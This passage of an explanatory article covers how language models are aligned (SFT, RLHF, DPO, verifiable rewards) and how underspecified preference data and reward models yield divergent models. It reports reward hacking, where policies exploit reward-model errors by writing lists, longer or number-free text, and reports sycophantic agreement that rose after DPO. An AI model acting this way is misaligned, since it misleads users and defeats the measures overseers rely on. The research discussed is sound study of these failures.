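# Underspecification in the alignment of language models

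## How a language model is aligned

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Aligning the model means training it further so that it behaves as its developers intend, which includes answering the question, following instructions, refusing some requests and keeping to the facts. Nobody can write this behaviour down as a formula, so developers supply examples, most often pairs of answers with the better one marked. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters until its output fits the examples. More than one model can fit the same examples equally well, which is roughly what underspecification means. The model that training produces depends on four choices: the data, the objective (the quantity that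 training minimises or maximises), the starting model (the model before alignment) and the training procedure (everything else about the run).

One prompt can show where each choice enters the process. A pupil types: "My teacher says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Is that right?" Answer A is "No. The wall is very long but only a few metres wide, far too narrow to see from there." Answer B is "Yes, your teacher is right! It is the only human structure visible from the Moon." The probabilities and rewards given for these answers are invented.

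### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage for the Olmo 3 models, whose data and code are public. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026, a practical guide to the later stages). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, as a quiz might.

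Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The loss is the one from pretraining, except that only the tokens of the response count:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ when given $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$. The amount of data varies widely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the pattern for ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare outputs. According to Lambert, the same stage of Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used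 about a million examples, most of them synthetic.

After SFT, the model answers the pupil. But the SFT loss contains no term for bad answers, and the myth about the wall is common on the web, so suppose the model now gives B twice the probability of A. The preference stage starts from this model. Its two-to-one odds already reflect a choice of training data, since a different pretraining corpus or set of demonstrations would have produced different odds.

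### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Whoever builds the dataset decides which prompts to include, who labels the responses (paid people or, very often now, another language model) and where the responses come from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model in training, and off-policy data are responses from any other source, such as a fixed public dataset. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction. If the model in training wrote both responses, the pair compares two things it is likely to write again. If a stronger model wrote the preferred response, it may be one that the starting model would almost never produce.

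Labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which they considered high for the task. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, treats such disagreement as a probability. It gives each response a score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and makes the probability that one response is preferred a sigmoid of the difference in reward:

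$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. This is a fairly strong assumption about people. Because the model uses a single number per response for every comparison, it cannot represent a group of labellers who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

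Developers can't observe the rewards directly, so they train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with a last layer that outputs one number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the dataset, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

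This loss depends only on differences in reward. Adding 100 to the reward of every possible reply to the pupil would change no predicted preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this as a known under-specification of such preference models. They prove that it is harmless for the next step, because rewards that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt lead to the same optimal model.

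### Reward with a penalty for moving away

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, called the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For each response the policy writes, we divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this value over many such responses. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every response, and large if the policy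 often writes responses that the reference model would hardly ever write.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Rafailov and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on, and that without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual algorithm for this objective has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current model, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that scored better than expected, in steps of limited size. The last stage of this form of RLHF is therefore on-policy, regardless of where the preference pairs came from.

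The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is proportional to the reference model times the exponential of reward over $\beta$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. To prove this, rewrite the objective as $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this policy, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal.

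In the pupil's case, let A's reward be 1 higher than B's. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{2}$, about 7.4. The starting odds were one to two, so A ends up 3.7 times as probable as B. With $\beta = 5$ the factor is only 1.2, and the trained model still gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. With $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is about 485 million, and the model almost never gives B. Choosing the objective therefore includes choosing $\beta$, which the preference pairs don't determine. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in a single experiment on film reviews. The result also depends directly on the starting model. At $\beta = 0.5$, a model that began with odds of a hundred to one for B would still strongly favor B after training.

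### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a second model and a lot of sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids both by rearranging the exact solution of the RLHF objective to express the reward in terms of the policy. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the solution and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

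2. Subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. This is what makes the method practical, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute.

3. Put the difference into the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of a human preference now contains only the optimal policy and the reference model.

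4. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ by the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y^+) - \hat{r}(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

Here $\hat{r}(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, with both probabilities taken for that response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response, A, minus that of the rejected response, B. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some steps the log-probability of A has risen by 2 and that of B has fallen by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$,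 the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5 and the loss has dropped to 0.47. A larger $\beta$ turns the same shift into a larger margin, so the loss flattens out sooner and the model tends to stay nearer to the reference. The loss depends only on the margin, so reducing it does not guarantee that A becomes more probable.

DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that they may arrive at very different policies when it fails. In practice they also train on different text, because ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset while RLHF with PPO keeps generating new responses. The first comparison favoured DPO. Using a model of about six billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference 61% of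 the time, against 57% for PPO's. Lambert reviews later comparisons and finds DPO slightly behind the reinforcement-learning methods, but still widely used because it is much simpler to run.

### Rewards from checkable answers

Some tasks need no reward model. If the prompt is an arithmetic problem or a programming exercise, a program can compare the answer with the known result or run the tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with such a rule-based checker, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains in describing the Olmo recipe.

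A common algorithm here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. The current model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the checker gives each a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. Each response then receives an advantage, its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two responses out of eight are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, subject to PPO's limit on step size and a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains that the group average replaces the extra network PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. When all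 eight responses are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no signal. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's main limitations, since it affects any task that is much too easy or much too hard for the model.

The pupil's question would probably not appear at this stage, because its correct answer is in free prose, which a simple rule cannot easily check. RLVR can still change the answer the pupil gets, because it updates the parameters that produce that answer.

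The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes both use supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order. Newer recipes are often longer. Lambert describes several from 2026 in which developers first train specialised models, more than ten in some cases, and then train a single model to match them on text that the single model generates.

### The training procedure

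Once the pairs, the loss and the starting model are fixed, developers must still set the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), the number of steps, the order of the examples and the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). For GRPO they must also set the number of responses per prompt. None of these settings has anything to do with the Great Wall, and developers mostly choose them by trial. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier generation of Olmo, describes a test of five learning rates for DPO, between 0.0000008 and 0.0000025, in which 0.000002 did best. The Olmo 2 models needed much higher rates than the recipe that had worked for Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues spent about 9 of 56 days on the stages after pretraining, and ran each stage several times with different settings.

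Answer B is a case of sycophantic agreement, in which the model sides with a wrong view in the user's message. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks this behaviour through the stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and remained elevated through RLVR. Part of the DPO data pairs responses from a strong model with responses from a much weaker one, and in another part GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged the responses. Training the SFT model on only the strong-against-weak pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training it on only the GPT-judged pairs.

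The data can therefore change this behaviour, but the comparison doesn't show whether they determine it, because it compares datasets and not objectives, starting models or procedures. Lambert holds that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data, but this doesn't establish which of those two matters more. If the finished model tells the pupil that the teacher is right, that answer could have come from the preference pairs, the value of $\beta$, the starting model's two-to-one odds, or a learning rate chosen from a list of five.

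## What underspecification means

In practice, a set of preference pairs allows many trained models, so we have to ask what else led a model to side with the pupil's teacher. Developers often cannot tell these models apart with their own tests. The standard account of underspecification comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

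### Equal scores, different models

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. A training pipeline (the data, the network, the optimisation algorithm and all its settings) is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. This matters because those models often behave differently on other kinds of data, and a pipeline that selects only for held-out performance returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

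One of the simplest examples in the paper is an epidemic. In the early weeks, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from those weeks are enough to estimate the growth rate, but not the transmission rate and D separately. For example, using invented figures, a transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. The pair that a fitting procedure returns depends on where its search starts.

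To detect underspecification in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same model many times with different seeds and ran stress tests on the copies. A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen to probe one required behaviour that testing on held-out data does not cover. A stratified test compares performance across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses inputs that differ from the training data in a known way. A contrastive test changes one detail that should not affect the output, for example by replacing "a man" with "a woman", and records whether the output changes.

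They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The larger spread is the sign of underspecification, because it shows differences between the copies that the ordinary test barely detected. The lower average shows only that pixelated images are harder to classify. Changing the brightness instead produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so the effect depends on how the images are altered.

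A wider spread could also be due to sampling chance, so they compared it with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the copies. The observed spread was much too large for that explanation on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, but not on the ordinary test set (p = 0.2). Pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones.

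The same researchers found similar results in language models. They pretrained BERT, an early Google language model, with five seeds and fine-tuned each version with 20 more. On a task of judging how similar two sentences are, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the models varied much more in how strongly they linked professions to gender, and the correlation between those links and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Performance on the similarity task only weakly predicted this correlation, so a developer who picked the most accurate model would have learned little about how much it relied on stereotypes.

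### One dataset, four kinds of failure

An example can separate underspecification from three other problems that are easily confused with it. Suppose a developer collects preference pairs in which pupils repeat something a teacher said. The teacher happens to be wrong in every pair, and the preferred reply contradicts the teacher. These data fit both the rule "prefer the true reply" and the rule "prefer the reply that contradicts the teacher", and so do held-out pairs from the same collection. The rules conflict only when the teacher is right, for example when a pupil asks whether the Great Wall is really thousands of kilometres long, as the teacher said. If one random seed produces a model that answers yes and another produces a model that answers no, the pipeline is *underspecified*.

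In a case of *misspecification*, the developer asks for the wrong thing. If the instructions had told labellers to choose whichever reply a pupil would enjoy more, they would have chosen answer B ("Yes, your teacher is right!"), and every well-trained model would agree with the teacher regardless of its seed. D'Amour and colleagues make a similar distinction between underspecification and what they call structural failure. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a model had to use it to get the best score. Retraining would reproduce that defect, whereas retraining an underspecified pipeline may produce a different one.

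*Reward hacking* means exploiting an error in the reward, whatever caused the error. Suppose the reward model has learned to favour contradiction. Reinforcement learning then exploits this error by making a flat "No" more probable for every pupil, including those whose teachers are right, and the measured reward rises as the answers get worse. The error in this example comes from underspecification, but a misspecified reward can be exploited in the same way.

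*Random noise* occurs when a labeller clicks the wrong button on a few pairs, or when a single trained model answers A in one sample and B in another. More labels or more samples average it out. Although the seed is random, each model follows its own rule consistently, so asking the contradicting model a thousand times would not bring its answers closer to those of the truthful one.

### Harmless and harmful freedom in a reward

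The simplest case of underspecification in alignment follows from the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding a term $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to the reward $r(x,y)$ leaves the likelihood of every preference dataset unchanged. Statisticians call $C(x)$ unidentifiable because no number of preference pairs can determine it.

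Rafailov and colleagues proved that this freedom is harmless for training a policy. It also doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which the model writes $n$ responses and a program returns the one with the highest reward, because all $n$ rewards rise or fall together.

Ambiguity in the zero point of a reward model's scores causes trouble when someone combines several models. If one model's scores sit ten points below the others' on some prompt, taking the lowest score across the group returns that model's scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls every model towards the same zero point. Whether an ambiguity is harmless therefore depends on how the reward is used. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025)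 calls this kind of ambiguity the primary obstacle to using learned rewards more widely, such as to carry a behaviour over to a new environment.

The harmful kind of freedom is in the rewards for responses that the data do not cover. Let $h(x,y)$ be zero for every response in the dataset and take any value for the rest. Adding $h$ to the reward also leaves the likelihood unchanged, but it changes the differences in reward between responses, and so changes the trained policy. Suppose the dataset compares only answers A and B, and the starting model sometimes gives a third reply, L, a list of ten facts about the Great Wall that never answers the question. The table shows two invented reward models that give identical rewards to A and B, and the policy that results from each at $\beta = 0.5$.

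| Reply | Starting model | Reward model 1 | Policy 1 | Reward model 2 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 30% | 1 | 79% | 1 | 5% |
| B (the myth) | 60% | 0 | 21% | 0 | 1% |
| L (list) | 10% | −2 | under 0.1% | 3 | 93% |

Both policies make A 3.7 times as probable as B, which fits the preference data, so the developer could not have told them apart by testing pairs of A and B. But the first policy usually gives the right answer, while the second almost never addresses the question.

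A real reward model cannot give L an arbitrary score, because the same parameters score every response. Its score for L depends on how the network generalises, which in turn depends on pretraining, the seed and many other factors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward hacking as optimisation that queries the reward where preference data constrain it poorly. The freedom in L's score shrinks as the data grow, unlike the freedom in $C(x)$. A few labelled comparisons between A and L would rule out one of the two reward models.

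### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues were the first to show clearly that real reward models differ in this harmful way. Three of them, D'Amour, Heller and Eisenstein, had worked on the 2020 paper, and the design resembles the BERT experiment. They pretrained T5, a Google text model, from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The seed determined the initial parameters and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

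The reward model had three tasks. It scored summaries of Reddit posts in the first and an assistant's replies for helpfulness in the second, and it learned both from human preference pairs. In the third, it learned from labels on single examples to judge whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpfulness and 91.3% on consistency, with standard deviations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 points. The largest standard deviation across all tasks and sizes was 1.2 points.

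Each reward model then chose among 16 new responses to each prompt. On the two preference tasks, two models from different pretraining seeds chose the same response only 39% to 45% of the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning agreed 55% to 70% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 6%, so even models with different pretraining seeds had learned something in common.

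This figure alone might exaggerate the problem, since a tiny difference in score can decide between two good summaries that are almost tied. To address this, the researchers also took the response each model scored highest and had the other models score it. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, with 64 candidates, that response received an average reward of 2.88 from the model used to select it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining seed and 2.35 from models with a different one. Some of the drop from 2.88 is unavoidable, because a model's top-scoring response tends to be one it overrates. But this can't explain why models with the same pretraining seed gave higher scores than those with a different one, since neither group was used to select the response. Models with the same seed probably share some of the selecting model's errors. The gap between the selecting model's score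 and that of models with a different pretraining seed grew from 0.15 with two candidates to 0.53 with 64.

Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement. While training a policy on Reddit summaries, the researchers sampled its output every 2,000 steps and had pairs of reward models rank the samples. The two models' rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining seeds. Using a different seed is about the smallest change a developer can make, so reward models built on different model families may well differ more.

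### What averaging removes

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-model ensemble: *pretrain ensembles*, whose members come from different pretraining seeds, and *finetune ensembles*, whose members share one pretrained model. A larger reward model compared each selected response with one from the starting model. For Reddit summaries, responses selected from 64 candidates won 85.3% of these comparisons when a single 3-billion-parameter reward model selected them, 87.3% when a finetune ensemble did and 90.0% when a pretrain ensemble did. The order was the same for helpfulness, though the differences were smaller.

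The benefit was larger under reinforcement learning, where the policy can move much further from its starting point. On the helpfulness task with the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 cut the evaluator's score from 1.43 to −0.35 when a single model supplied the reward. With a pretrain ensemble, the score fell only from 1.51 to 1.22. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. Ensembles still beat single models, but the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking than the first one.

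Some errors survived in every ensemble. Policies trained for helpfulness began to answer in lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but after training the figure was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Policies trained for consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

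These patterns survived for different reasons. In the Reddit data the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the labels favoured length a little and training amplified this. The preference data did not favour lists in the same way, so the models' bias towards them must have come from how the models generalised. Two of the five ended up with far fewer lists, which suggests that the data did not determine this behaviour. Members of an ensemble may therefore agree only because similar networks generalise in similar ways, even where the data does not determine the answer.

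*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported better results with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. It tested two cautious ways to combine their scores, taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 candidates, both methods practically eliminated the decline in performance from over-optimisation. With PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty. But a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It both labelled the training pairs and scored the final policies, so any fault it shared with the smaller models would have counted as correct. That may be why Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human-labelled data, got a less favourable result.

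Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why some errors survive. In their simplest case, the error of judge $j$ is a part $c$ that all judges share plus a part $u_j$ of its own. With $J$ judges and independent parts,

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

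Adding judges shrinks only the second term of the first formula. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. The shared part $c$ doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement, so a panel can be unanimous and wrong. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores cannot be used to identify a shared error that varies with the response. Adding any such quantity to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a fresh human label or an answer that a program can check.

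They tested five judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and they selected the one the judges scored highest on average. That solution was correct for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct one among the 32. The panel beat the average single judge by about 3 percentage points, and none of the more elaborate ways to combine the scores clearly beat a plain average. The test is narrow, since the model that wrote the solutions solved only 3% of the problems, but the result fits the theory that averaging helps somewhat and leaves most of the error in place.

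Disagreement between reward models can still be informative. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward heads (the final layers that turn a network's internal state into a score) on the same preference data. The heads disagreed about individual scores and about the difference in score between preferred and rejected responses. Offsets of the form $C(x)$ cancel in that difference, so they can't explain the second disagreement, which is the harmful kind. However, all ten heads shared one frozen network and trained for only half a pass through the data. Some of the disagreement may be left over from the heads' random starting values, and the experiment doesn't measure differences that arise in pretraining.

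Banerjee and colleagues then made the penalty for moving away from the reference model stronger wherever the heads disagreed. They trained 80 policies from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, with this penalty and 80 with the ordinary one. A larger reward model scored 29% of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty as worse than the starting model, against 5% of those trained with the new one. The average result was statistically the same for both groups. A developer who trains only one policy would have good reason to want the lower risk, but if Afrin and Shihab are right, the method doesn't protect against errors that all ten heads share.

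### Is all learning underspecified?

Calling a pipeline underspecified is not very informative by itself. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a sceptic could argue that every model ever trained was underspecified and that alignment is no different. D'Amour and colleagues largely agree. They write that a complex model will almost certainly be underspecified in some respect, and that the task is to make sure this does not affect the behaviours an application needs. The term becomes informative once someone names the held-out test on which the models agree and the stress test on which they differ.

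The objection overlooks how training uses a learned reward. A classifier's errors on pixelated photographs do not make such photographs more common, but in RLHF the policy writes the text that the reward model scores, and the objective favours whatever text scores highest. Such text includes good responses, but also responses that the reward model overrates, which tend to occur where preference data are sparse. Optimisation therefore moves the policy towards the region where equally accurate reward models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they measured falling agreement between reward models during reinforcement learning.

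Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the effect for best-of-n sampling. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the selected response overstates its quality by at most $s\sqrt{2 \log n}$ on average, leaving aside offsets that depend only on the prompt. The limit is 2.4 standard deviations for 16 candidates and 4.3 for 12,500. It grows slowly, but it assumes that $s$ stays fixed during the search. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and errors may not stay the same size on text unlike any the labellers saw.

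A hospital that wants to use an image classifier can first test it on photographs of some of its own patients. The developer of a reward model can't run the equivalent test in advance, because the text on which the reward must be accurate doesn't exist until the policy has trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks for reward models consist of responses from other sources, whereas during RLHF the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Accuracy figures from these benchmarks may therefore be misleading.

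Experiments support this. In a synthetic setting, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation between reward models' accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2 and the performance of the policies trained on them. It recommends testing reward models on prompts close to those used in training.

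Developers can narrow the gap by collecting new labels on the policy's own responses during training, or by keeping a strong KL penalty, which also limits how much the policy can improve. DPO has no separate reward model, but a related gap appears after training, because its loss is computed on a fixed set of responses and users read new ones. The problem is mildest when the reward is a rule. A program that compares the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known result is as reliable at the end of training as at the start, because it was not fitted to a sample of responses. But it checks only the final answer, so the response's length, tone and reasoning remain as underspecified as before.

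## What a preference pair does and does not say

A preference label covers the whole response, unlike a program that checks only the final answer, but it reduces the comparison to a single bit. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the responses in a pair usually differ in many ways, and that the label does not show which difference mattered. The paper also points out that the label is relative, so it does not show whether the preferred response is good, or better than what the model already writes.

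### Many differences, one label

Answer A to the pupil is true and answer B is false. But A also begins with "No", gives a reason and has no exclamation mark. Any of these differences could account for the label, and a model that had learned only to avoid exclamation marks would rank the pair correctly. More pairs don't help if they all share the same irrelevant difference, as the pairs with the mistaken teachers do.

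Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied a common way of building such pairs. For each of 10,000 safety prompts, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response and the model in training wrote the rejected one. In a second version, the model wrote all the responses itself, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. After DPO, the researchers measured how often the trained models complied with harmful requests. Models trained on their own responses complied least, and pairing a model's responses with those of a stronger model gave some of the worst results. When the researchers built pairs from general-purpose prompts instead, the choice of method hardly affected scores on five ordinary benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have seen the safety problem.

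The training loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier easily separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned GPT-4o's style rather than what makes a response safe. The evidence is indirect, but the conclusion fits the data, since every preferred response had GPT-4o's style and some of the rejected ones may have been safe.

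A model may not learn from the criterion behind the labels, even if that criterion is clear. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of solutions to the same 3,500 mathematics problems. They tried all four combinations: right preferred to wrong, right to right, wrong to wrong, and wrong to right. The model started at about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks and ended between 71.9% and 73.0%, whichever combination it trained on. Training on right preferred to wrong did best, but even the reversed pairs helped a little. In a separate experiment, a language model rated how well each step of a solution followed from the one before. Selecting pairs with a large difference in this rating worked most consistently, and 5,000 selected pairs could match the full set of 16,500.

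### Better, but not necessarily good

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues illustrate the second gap with scores. Suppose the preferred responses in a dataset would score about 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones about 6. A model whose own responses would score 9 may get worse if training makes the preferred responses more probable. This case is realistic because about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, come from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the researchers wanted to align.

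But instead of falling to 8, the model could continue in the direction from 6 to 8 and end up above 9. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed this with bold section headings. A small Llama model used 5.9 headings per response on average, and supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Pairs that preferred three headings to two gave a direction but no target, and DPO on them raised the average to 81.1, so that nearly every word became a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged.

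Geng and colleagues found the same effect on ordinary benchmarks. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT and built preference pairs in which the preferred response came from Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Neither Qwen model was clearly stronger than the Tülu model. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data raised it slightly less, although much stronger models had written and judged the responses in that data.

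To explain this, they analysed logistic regression, a much simpler model. A student learns to prefer the labels of one weak teacher to those of a weaker one. The difference between the teachers points towards the truth on average, because the better teacher is closer to it, even though either teacher alone may pull the student away from the truth. With many dimensions, the teachers' errors are mostly unrelated to the student's, so the student improves, provided training stops before it learns too many of those errors.

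The effect has limits. When Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model to prefer responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from one with 32 or 14 billion, it became worse, although both responses in each pair were far better than its own. The probabilities of both responses fell, so they suspect that training made good behaviour less likely. Training a model to prefer the response labelled "better" can therefore improve or worsen it, depending on how good the model already is compared with the two responses.

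### Four datasets from the same prompts

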